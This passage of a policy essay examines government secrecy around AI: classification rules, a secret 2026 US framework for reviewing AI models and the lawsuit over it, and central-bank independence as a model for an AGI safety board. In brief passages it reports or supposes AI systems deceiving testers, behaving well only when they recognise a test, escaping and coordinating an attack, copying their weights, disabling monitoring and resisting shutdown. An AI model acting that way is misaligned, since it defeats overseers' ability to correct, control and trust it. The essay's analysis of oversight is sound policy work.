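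The executive order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging that they do not reveal separately. For example, an electricity contract, a chip order and a few job advertisements might together reveal where and when a project was about to train its largest system. AI strengthens the case for this rule, since it can search and combine millions of documents with little effort.

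Secrecy is hard to limit because almost any fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with others, and an outsider cannot rule this out without seeing the other facts. The argument that disclosure can cause irreversible harm also applies to withholding. If officials hide evidence that a system is deceiving its testers, and the project then gives that system control of important computers, publishing the evidence a year later will not undo the damage. Caution may therefore favor disclosure when the secret is a sign of danger.

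Hathaway goes further and calls the trade-off between democracy and security "mostly illusory", because overclassification distracts people from the secrets that matter and stops agencies from working together. She is probably right about the system as a whole, but some individual disclosures could still harm security.

### Remedies

Under the order, classification of permanently valuable records generally ends after 25 years, but agencies can ask to exempt nine kinds of information. ISOO's *Agencies Eligible to Receive Referrals from Automatic Declassification* (2026) explains that an appeals panel must approve these exemptions, some of which last 50 or 75 years. Restricted nuclear data does not expire. AI methods go out of date so quickly that 25 years is far too long. The order also allows classification to end when a particular event happens, which would suit an AGI project better. A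 classification guide could require a method to be declassified once a competitor had published it, and a safety result to be declassified before the project deployed the system.

Independent review is slow. The appeals panel, made up of experts and senior officials, can overrule an agency, and only the president can reverse the panel's decisions. But it had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). New procedures that month required the panel's staff to look for rulings that could settle many appeals at once, and to check that agencies change their guides afterwards. These changes are useful, but someone asking about a safety test could still wait years.

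The Public Interest Declassification Board has nine members, appointed by the president and congressional leaders, and can only advise. It has long asked for the release of two sets of records from the 9/11 Commission, including a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board complains that the records remain classified more than two decades later, contrary to the commission's wishes.

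Reviewers also mostly ask whether information meets the legal standard for classification, when for an AGI project they should ask whether the public's need to know outweighs the need for secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* (2016) points out that the order accepts that the public interest may sometimes outweigh the need for secrecy, but offers no formal way to raise the issue. The head of the agency that classified the information decides. So if a test result meets the legal standard, nobody outside the agency can force its release by showing that citizens urgently need it, unless the president or Congress steps in. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that Congress has the final say under some procedures. The Senate's rules allow it to vote to disclose a secret over the president's objection, but it appears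 never to have done so.

Penalties for overclassifying would address the incentives directly. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, rewarding employees who successfully challenge a marking, and spending the equivalent of 10% of each agency's classification costs on declassification. The rewards are more promising than the fines because they give colleagues a reason to challenge markings. An official who has to choose between a possible fine and a possible prison sentence will still classify.

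Presidents have announced classification reforms before. In 2009 Obama wrote that the government must not withhold information "simply to avoid embarrassment", and he ordered agencies to review all their classification guides. By April 2011, with over a year still to run, the review had produced no known results (Aftergood 2011, *Obama Classification Reform Effort Fails to Take Hold*). White House talks on new rules began in 2022 but had led to no new policy by the end of fiscal year 2024.

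The second Trump administration has moved both to limit secrecy and to expand it. In March 2025 the president told agencies to check whether they were classifying more than necessary, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) replied in June without recommending that any of its policies be eliminated. ClearanceJobs reported that the President's Management Agenda, which sets priorities for running the government, now lists overclassification as a security risk and a failure of governance. But CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a plan to let the defense secretary refuse requests for certain unclassified records. Limits on classification would achieve little if officials could withhold the same documents without classifying them.

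Agencies are also turning to software. *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* records the declassification board's discussion of an automated classification system from the Air Force. AI could apply classification guides more consistently than tired employees do and clear old files much faster. But a system trained on past decisions would learn to overclassify, and an AGI project would be using its own product to decide what the public may know about the project.

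None of these measures would have stopped Colonel Haywood, who gave his instruction in secret and had no outside reviewer. Congress could require an AGI project to disclose serious accidents and failed safety tests to the public, without the technical details that a rival could use, so that the project's classifiers could not decide to keep them secret. Congress's own auditors could check what the project left out. An official who classified a failed test to hide it would then be breaking the law.

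## The secret US framework for reviewing AI models

In the summer of 2026, the US government began reviewing the most advanced AI models before companies released them. It has shown the rules for these reviews to some of those companies but refused to show them to the public. The reviews are the nearest existing case of secret government decisions about advanced AI, though they are not an AGI project, since companies build, own and sell the models and federal officials only examine them. They offer some evidence of whether officials hide only what security requires.

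### From the executive order to the finished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

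The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for companies with such models. A company can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets access. It can also help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The order does not classify this framework, and it rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or permit.

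Ten days later, the government showed that it could restrict models without the framework. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reports that the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow way around the models' safeguards. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30, after negotiating privately with the company.

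The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models with the companies that make them and had published some of its findings. In early June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told it to stop publishing. Gizmodo, citing the report, tied the instruction to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Office of Sen. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) pointed out that the center had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. A blanket halt would hide such warnings along with any findings that attackers could use.

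The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). The next day, officials went over the final version with invited companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that allied governments and uninvited companies learned nothing.

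Some details of the framework have reached reporters, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) summarizes them. The framework covers only models whose weights the company keeps private. During the 30-day review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs all access and limits use even by the company's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review. A model is covered if it has advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but the framework apparently doesn't clearly define either "advanced capabilities" or what would endanger national security. If so, officials have wide discretion, and outsiders do not know which official is responsible for using it.

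### The lawsuit over the records

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July to work with companies on fixing software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order an answer by the end of the month, arguing that companies released new models so often that the information would be out of date within weeks.

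The first release, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of these pages, which are almost entirely blocks of gray. They show little except that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15 Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request to four categories of records: the framework's text, the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. Despite that agreement, the administration declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of October 30 withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its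 AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists each record without revealing its contents:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within the government |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 pages | Confidential advice within the government |
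| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners may have a model early, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

When Bot Mutiny published its account on November 6, it had found no court ruling on these grounds.

### The government's reasons

In August, the government hardly argued that secrecy was necessary. A White House official conceded that some of the material was unclassified but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official was right about the law, because the order doesn't require publication. But the official was claiming that the government may withhold information unless it is forced to release it, which has nothing to do with security.

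By October the government's position had changed. The letter said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The exemption it invoked applies only to properly classified information, so the government now treats at least part of the framework as classified. The official in August may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document afterwards. The rules allow officials to classify a document even after a member of the public has requested it, if a senior official directs it.

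The other grounds for withholding the framework vary in strength. Companies do have an interest in keeping their customer lists private, and the government drew its trusted partners from such lists. The 2015 law mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it is an odd basis for withholding rules the government wrote. The exemption for confidential advice lets officials and their lawyers speak frankly before a decision, but it is harder to apply to the finished rules. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified directive on foreign aid, partly because the administration had circulated it widely while claiming it was a confidential presidential communication. The White House has shown its AI framework even to companies outside the government.

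The letter also claimed that no part of any record could be separated out and released. That is hard to believe of the framework, since the executive order already made the framework's purpose and the 30-day limit public. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether any part can be released.

### The critics' reasons

Opposition to the secrecy crosses party lines. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, has 28 signatories, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute. They accept that officials may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but want its standards, requirements and structure made public.

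One of their complaints is that companies do not compete on equal terms when only some know the rules. The three largest developers helped edit the draft, while a small laboratory cannot design a model to meet rules it has never read. Governments routinely consult the companies they regulate, but US agencies normally have to publish a draft regulation and let anyone comment. The White House avoided that step by making the framework voluntary.

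The critics also fear favoritism, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and a government that helps decide who gets it could reward its friends. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has used regulation to make companies compete for its favor and has retaliated against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. Nobody has shown that the choice of trusted partners was corrupt, but outsiders could hardly show this without the names or the criteria, and honest officials would have just as much trouble proving they chose fairly.

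The third complaint is about legal authority. A truly voluntary program needs very little, because companies can decline. After the June directive, however, a company might reasonably doubt that declining was safe. Protect Democracy therefore calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the directive came before the framework and rested on export-control law. But the public cannot tell how voluntary the framework is without knowing what happens to a company that refuses.

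### What security can justify

The framework is a shallow secret because the public knows it exists, which is why reporters could ask about it and a nonprofit could sue. Its rules are still close to what legal scholars call secret law. The security argument for secrecy is much stronger for some parts of the program than for others.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves, which Protect Democracy did not ask for. The tests may draw on software flaws that the NSA knows about and attackers do not, and developers could train models on the questions if they were published.

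It did not ask for the threshold either, though the case for hiding that is weaker. The order clearly classifies the testing process, and Axios reads it as classifying the threshold too. Secrecy may not prevent developers from stopping just short of the threshold, because the order allows officials to share the assessments with them, and no one else is in a position to do this. The government could keep the exact scores secret and still describe the threshold in words, for instance as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Voters could then say whether they thought it was too high or too low.

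An adversary would learn almost nothing from the deadlines and procedures. The 30-day limit is already public, but the public does not know whether officials can extend it, whether a company may release a model over their objection, or how the company could appeal.

The framework's legal authority is the hardest part to justify keeping secret. The only record the government identified on the subject is a draft written nine days before Trump signed the order. Lawyers' advice on that draft may deserve confidentiality, but officials could name the statute they rely on without releasing the advice. If they rely on no statute, Congress and the companies should know that too.

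The reports that OpenAI and outside evaluators published on its escaped agents show how much detail about a dangerous system can be made public. On August 26, about six weeks after the July incident, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators, published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. As Protect Democracy points out, these evaluators cannot know whether the federal review tests for such behavior, so they may duplicate its work or leave the same gaps.

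### What Congress has seen

There is no public sign that any member of Congress has read the framework. On August 4, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, a member of the Gang of Eight, wrote to the administration asking what standards it used, which officials decided, what the legal authority was and how companies could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which would have separated the rules from the sensitive details. On September 1, Protect Democracy told the court that Congress had not seen the rules. In October, two Democratic senators were still asking how much the industry had influenced the unreleased document, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A few leaders could have received a closed briefing without anyone outside knowing.

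The laws that require officials to brief congressional leaders on covert actions and special access programs probably do not cover the framework. It is not a covert action, and there is no public evidence that it is a special access program.

Little legislation has dealt directly with disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written in July, mentions one bill that would require testing of certain models before release, and a draft of another, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with provisions on transparency and security testing. The bill and the draft both predate the framework, so neither responded to the White House's refusal to publish it. The five senators wanted Congress and the administration to write a public framework into law.

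Congress has some leverage over GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress could refuse a long extension until it had seen the terms on which companies take part.

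### How far the case applies to an AGI project

A secret national AGI project would be harder to check than this framework because the government might never release its systems. Companies reviewed under the framework still sell their models, so customers and independent testers have a chance to find out if the NSA wrongly clears one.

A secret AGI project might also be harder to sue for its records. The four agencies in Protect Democracy's case must answer records requests, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council, which advises the president, does not have to. A president who ran an AGI project from a similar office could try to exempt its files from the law that produced even the October index.

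The case is weaker evidence about how officials in a secret AGI project would behave, because it involves only one administration and a court may still order the framework's release. Outsiders also can't tell whether the reviews are careful. Still, secrecy spread quickly. The president classified a set of tests in June, and by the end of October the government was withholding every page it had found, including its record on its own legal authority. Officials running an AGI project would probably have stronger reasons for secrecy.

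To prevent this kind of secrecy in an AGI project, Congress would have to pass a law that names the documents officials must publish, such as the standards for stopping work and the procedure for overruling a safety objection, and sets a publication date for each. Limiting what the project may classify would not be enough, because leaving the framework unclassified, as Executive Order 14409 did, gave nobody a right to read it.

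## Whether an expert body could govern AGI as central banks govern money

A law can list the documents an AGI project must publish, but someone still has to decide whether a particular system is safe enough to use. A president who wants to beat China may be a poor judge of that, and Congress may be too slow. Democracies give some decisions of this kind to an insulated body, a public institution shielded from day-to-day political control. The central bank is the best-known example. If voters accept unelected experts setting interest rates, they might also accept such experts deciding when an AGI project must stop.

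### Why elected governments gave up control of interest rates

Lower interest rates make borrowing cheaper, so people and firms spend more and unemployment falls. Prices tend to rise later. A government facing an election can therefore cut rates to create jobs before the vote and leave the inflation until afterwards.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government has this problem, and Robert Barro and David Gordon built a simple model of it in 1983. Inflation creates jobs only if it is higher than people expected when they agreed on wages. Suppose the government's score is *b*(π − *e*) − *a*π²/2, where π is inflation, *e* is the inflation people expected, *b* is the value of each point of surprise inflation, and *a* measures how much inflation hurts. Once wages are fixed, the government does best by choosing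 π = *b*/*a*.

With b = 4 and a = 1, a government that has persuaded everyone to expect no inflation can create 4% inflation and score 16 − 8 = 8. But workers and firms can do the same calculation, so they expect 4%. The inflation then surprises nobody and creates no jobs, and the government scores −8. It would have scored 0 if it could have committed itself to zero inflation. Handing the decision to an official who gains nothing from surprise inflation solves the problem, because her b is zero.

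The historical evidence mostly fits. President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election, and White House tapes recorded some of the conversations. Inflation rose from about 3% that year to 12% in late 1974, though an oil shock and the end of price controls caused much of the rise. The economist Thomas Drechsel used records of presidents' meetings with Fed officials to isolate the effect of pressure. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises prices by roughly 8%. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 while demanding lower rates, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

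Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. The economist Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause, since a country where powerful groups hate inflation will probably have both low inflation and an independent bank. He may be partly right, but this does not account for cases like Turkey, where inflation rose sharply after a leader took control of the central bank.

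### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give this much authority to people voters cannot remove. He does not think expertise is a sufficient reason, because ministers can hire experts as advisers and make the decisions themselves. His main tests are:

- Legislators have set a clear goal in law, and outsiders can tell whether the body is meeting it.
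- The public's preference about that goal is reasonably settled.
- The body does not have to make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.
- Elected politicians would have trouble keeping a commitment that the public wants them to keep.
- The body publishes its reasons and enough information for others to judge its work.
- The law says in advance what happens in an emergency, including who may extend the body's powers.

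Tucker also wants a community of experts outside the body who can criticize it. Central banks come fairly close to meeting his conditions when they set interest rates. He is more worried about the other jobs they have taken on, such as rescuing banks and buying huge amounts of debt.

### How the Federal Reserve became less secretive

The Fed used to be much more secretive than Tucker would allow. Until 1994, its rate-setting committee did not announce its decisions when it made them, so traders had to guess them from the Fed's dealings in the money markets.

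Fed officials defended this secrecy in court. In 1975 David Merrill, a law student, sued for prompt release of the committee's instructions to its traders. The Fed replied that early disclosure would disturb markets, help speculators and raise the government's borrowing costs. While the case was under way, in 1976, it also stopped producing the detailed accounts of its meetings that it had been releasing after five years. The Fed largely won the case, but later gave up most of the secrecy it had defended:

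| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that staff had kept transcripts of meetings since 1976, which most committee members had not known. The Fed agreed to release them after about five years |
| 1994 | The committee began announcing changes in policy on the day it made them |
| 2000 | It committed itself to a statement after every regular meeting, even if nothing had changed |
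| 2005 | It began publishing minutes three weeks after each meeting, about twice as fast as before |
| 2011 | The chair began holding regular press conferences, at first four times a year |
| 2012 | The committee announced an inflation goal of 2% |

The harm that officials had predicted in court did not occur. Most economists now think that explaining decisions makes monetary policy work better, because people who know what the Fed intends adjust their plans sooner. Officials who sincerely believe that secrecy is essential can therefore be wrong for decades. But the Fed could try openness with little risk because it could have stopped issuing statements if they had caused trouble, whereas an AGI project could not take back a training method once a rival had read it.

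Publishing transcripts also had a drawback. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared meetings before and after committee members learned that transcripts would be published. Newer members came better prepared and used more data, but they also became less willing to challenge the discussion. A safety board would need to avoid the second effect, perhaps by releasing votes and reasons quickly and transcripts later.

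Central banks still keep some secrets. If the public learned that a bank had taken an emergency loan, its customers might rush to withdraw their money. Since 2010, US law has required the Fed to name banks that borrow from its standing lending facility, but only after about two years. Congress openly chose both the secrecy and its time limit, which is close to what Thompson meant by second-order publicity.

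### An AGI authority under the same tests

Suppose Congress created a board of seven experts with long terms and the power to approve or block each new system in a national AGI project, much as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The board would have trouble with Tucker's first test. A separate statistics agency publishes the inflation rate every month, but nobody has a comparable measure of safety. Congress could set a maximum risk, as American nuclear regulators do when they aim for less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. But those regulators have decades of records on how pumps and valves fail. An AGI board would have no such records for a system more capable than any before it, and the system might behave well during safety testing only because it recognized that it was being tested.

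A narrower goal would be easier to check. Congress could forbid the project to use any system that had tried to copy its own weights, disabled its monitoring or resisted being shut down in tests. The board would then decide whether a system had done any of these things. The rule would not cover dangers that Congress had not foreseen, but outsiders with access to the records could at least tell whether the board was doing its job.

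Central bankers' mistakes also show up in time to correct them. The Fed kept interest rates near zero until March 2022 because it expected inflation to pass. The error was obvious by that June, when inflation reached 9.1%. The Fed raised rates by more than five percentage points in 16 months, and inflation fell to about 3%, though families had already lost real income. If an AGI board wrongly blocked a safe system, nobody might ever find out, and if it approved one that was hiding its aims, the error might not be noticed until the system was beyond control.

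Whether public preferences are settled depends on the decision. People argue about interest rates, but hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation. They disagree more deeply about whether to build AGI at all. Sanders and Casar want prison sentences for building it, while Trump says the country must win the race to build it. A board's expertise could not settle that disagreement. People probably agree much more widely that a government should not run a system it cannot switch off.

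The test about values and distribution rules out even more. Higher interest rates hurt borrowers and help savers, but legislators can use taxes and benefits to compensate borrowers. An expert body would be distributing wealth and power directly if it decided which companies could use AGI, which jobs the government would automate first or which allies would share the system. If it also decided who could give the system orders, legislators might no longer be able to correct its choices.

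The strongest argument for an insulated body is that it could keep commitments others would be tempted to break. Before training starts, nearly everyone would agree to pause after a failed safety test. When the test fails and a rival is two months behind, the same people will be tempted to explain the result away. Promises to keep inflation low are similarly easy to make and hard to keep. A board that gains nothing from winning the race could hold them to the pause, but its members could not own shares in the companies or hope for a job in the project.

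Unlike a government that breaks its word by creating surprise inflation, one that cuts short an AGI pause because a rival has stolen the model's weights may be right. The economist Kenneth Rogoff found a milder version of this problem in 1985. A central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does will keep average inflation low, but will respond too little when a shock throws people out of work. An AGI board that cared only about accidents might similarly do too little about a real threat from abroad.

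The Bank of England Act 1998 offers a possible solution. It lets ministers take back control of interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances", but their order lapses within 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. Ministers have never used the power. Under a similar rule, a president could overrule an AGI board only if he announced it publicly, and the order would expire unless Congress voted for it. The intelligence behind the order could stay secret. Even 28 days might be too long for a dangerous system, so the rule would also have to forbid irreversible steps until Congress voted.

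The board could publish its decisions, votes and reasons in general terms, but outsiders would find them much harder to check than the Fed's. Economists outside the Fed have most of the data its officials use, and many publicly disagree with it every month. Independent AI researchers could check the board's decisions in the same way only if the project gave them access.

A board would therefore pass several of the tests, at least in part, if it applied safety limits written by Congress and could delay work but not order it. It would fail most of them if it decided whether the country should build AGI or who would benefit.

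*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman, proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators from different countries watch for dangers to the world's banks. Bremmer and Suleyman call this approach "technoprudentialism". Preventing financial crises is a better analogy for governing AI than setting interest rates is, since in both cases the aim is to prevent rare disasters. But it is also one of the central-bank jobs that make Tucker uneasy, because a year without a crisis may be due to good regulation or to luck. The Financial Stability Board also cannot give orders to governments, so a copy of it could warn about an American AGI project but not stop it.

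### Dahl's argument against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a similar idea for an earlier technology in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought Americans had already let a small group of officials and strategists take over decisions about nuclear war, with little public control. He called rule by such a group "guardianship," after Plato's proposal that philosophers trained from childhood should govern.

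Dahl took the case for guardians seriously, because ordinary citizens know little about nuclear missiles and have no time to learn, and a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. But he argued that governing well also requires moral understanding, to which experts have no special claim. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but her training does not qualify her to judge whether threatening to kill them is right. Experts' technical knowledge is also limited, because nobody has fought a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers and specialists have only theories about one. Finally, guardians would have to keep wanting what is good for everyone after years of holding power that nobody could take away.

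All of this applies at least as well to AGI. The people who know most about training it disagree widely about how dangerous it is, and many of them have careers and fortunes that depend on the answer. They also have no more authority than anyone else on the moral question of whether a cure for cancer would justify a 2% chance of disaster.

Dahl accepted some delegation. A patient can let a surgeon decide how to treat her and remain free to leave the hospital, and a people can delegate in the same way if it keeps the final say and can judge the results. A defender of an AGI board can reply that it would be delegation of this kind, with limits set in public law that Congress could amend. This reply works for a board that can only veto decisions. It is weaker for a board that directs the project, because a group in command of AGI might be able to prevent anyone from taking the power back.

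### Objections to central bank independence itself

Some political theorists think the central bank is a bad model even for money. Leah Downey argues in *Our Money* that monetary policy is unavoidably political and that central bank independence weakens the legislature that is supposed to be in charge. Congress can in principle rewrite the Fed's instructions whenever it likes, but that power is of little use if members never make decisions about money and so stop learning how. Downey wants legislators to return to the subject regularly and make real choices, so that they stay capable of governing it.

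Others object to the effects of central banks' decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought trillions of dollars of bonds, which raised the prices of shares and other assets. The Bank of England calculated in 2012 that the richest 5% of British households held 40% of those assets. Jens van 't Klooster, another political theorist, argues that the legislators who wrote central banks' mandates did not foresee such measures, so officials had to make political choices with little guidance.

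Defenders reply that the bond purchases also saved jobs, mostly for people who owned few shares, and later research at the Bank of England found the overall effect on inequality was small. Defenders also point out that politicians who dislike the distribution can change taxes. Tucker accepts part of the criticism and wants legislators to set clearer limits on what central banks may do in a crisis.

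Downey's objection is the more serious one for AGI. Congress had decades of experience with banking before it created the Fed, but it has almost none with AGI and would be delegating the subject before learning about it. Members could easily treat the board's existence as a reason to stop paying attention. A law that expired every year or two would force them to revisit the subject, but it would also give each new majority a chance to threaten the board, which insulation is meant to prevent.

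### Whether US law would allow an insulated AGI body

Until recently, Congress could have protected an AGI board by letting the president dismiss its members only for a good reason, as it had done for dozens of existing commissions. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it probably no longer can. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

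Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning was partly democratic. He wrote that officials who carry out the laws use the president's power, and that they answer to him, and through him to the people, only if he can remove them. Dahl might have had some sympathy for this argument. But a president who can fire a safety board for a decision he dislikes can also break the commitment the board exists to keep, and voters may not hear about it if the dispute is classified.

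An AGI board would very likely fall under the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court's view of executive power includes making rules for private parties, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court. A board that ordered AI companies to stop training would be using similar powers. If the project were part of the government, the board would give orders to the president's own staff, perhaps including the military, which he commands under the Constitution.

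The Supreme Court made an exception for the Fed in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day. A 5–4 majority held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from dismissal without cause. Roberts based this on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it became nearly worthless, and then limited its own power by giving the job to a bank with private directors. Alexander Hamilton wanted the First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, to be under "a private not a public Direction" so that nobody would suspect politicians of manipulating it.

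An AGI board has no such predecessors. Congress also could not safely make it a department of the Fed, because the court declined in a footnote to the ruling to approve new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Commercial banks own the Fed's regional branches, so copying the Fed's structure would give AI companies a stake in the body that regulates them.

Justices on both sides doubted that the Fed is so different. When an unsigned order in 2025 described the Fed as a special case, Justice Elena Kagan called the order a puzzle and wrote that the Fed's independence rested on the same foundations as that of other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025). The dissenters in the Slaughter case asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. Justice Clarence Thomas argued instead that presidents should be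 able to fire the Fed's governors too, since the early banks neither officially set monetary policy nor regulated other banks. The critics have a point, because the economic argument for insulation, that politicians will be tempted to break their promises, does not apply only to money. But the majority relied on tradition, which leaves little room for an institution that had no counterpart in 1791.

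Even the Fed's protection is incomplete. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. The Supreme Court found that he had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond, since a social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not count. It also held that "cause" for removal must be fairly serious and depends partly on how closely the misconduct relates to the job. It did not decide whether the allegation was serious enough, and it left Trump free to try again.

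He did so in October, when he set up a committee to investigate her and ordered a hearing at the White House, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made and said she would not attend, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports. The hearing is now due on December 14. The protection has worked so far, since Cook has kept her seat for more than 15 months. But few people would want to defend themselves for that long, and a member of an AGI board who expected the same treatment might hesitate before voting to stop the president's project. The president could also revoke the board member's security clearance, as he could an auditor's, and leave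 her in office without access to the evidence.

Congress still has other ways to make a board hard to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, so that a commission balanced between the parties cannot act without a member from the minority. For AGI, the effect would depend on what happens when the board cannot act. If the project may continue unless the board objects, a president can prevent an objection by firing its members. But if the project needs the board's approval to use a new system, firing them would block that system until the Senate confirmed replacements. The president could still nominate people who would approve anything, but only in public, and the Senate could reject them. Nobody knows whether the courts would allow this restriction if the president said the system was needed to defend the country.

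## Whether leaks are an adequate democratic check

If a president fired an AGI safety board, or a congressional committee never asked for the failed tests, someone inside the project could still tell the public. Americans learned about the CIA's secret prisons and the mass collection of telephone records through leaks, so a defender of a classified project could argue that any serious abuse would probably come out.

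The word "leak" covers acts with different legal and democratic standing. In lawful whistleblowing, an employee takes a secret to someone entitled to hear it, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. In an unauthorized disclosure, she gives it to the press, which is usually a crime. In planting, senior officials pass secrets to reporters and ask not to be named. Voters then learn only what those officials want them to know, so planting does little to hold the officials to account.

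### Sagar's argument

Sagar, who showed that nobody can check overseers working in secret, considers leaks the best remedy available but still distrusts them. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that judges and legislators often defer to the executive because they lack information and cannot tell how much harm a disclosure would do, so insiders and reporters expose more abuses than courts or Congress do. Manosevitz, reviewing the book for the CIA's journal, summarizes Sagar as arguing that Congress investigates well once a leak has given it something to investigate. The Senate's study of CIA interrogation fits this pattern, since it grew out of a newspaper report about destroyed videotapes.

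But Sagar points out that the people who disclose and publish secrets are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives". Leakers also tend to see only part of a program. An engineer who discovers that managers ignored a failed safety test may not know that another team has since fixed the fault. Most leakers stay anonymous because they fear retaliation, so readers can't tell whether a source wants to expose wrongdoing or damage a rival.

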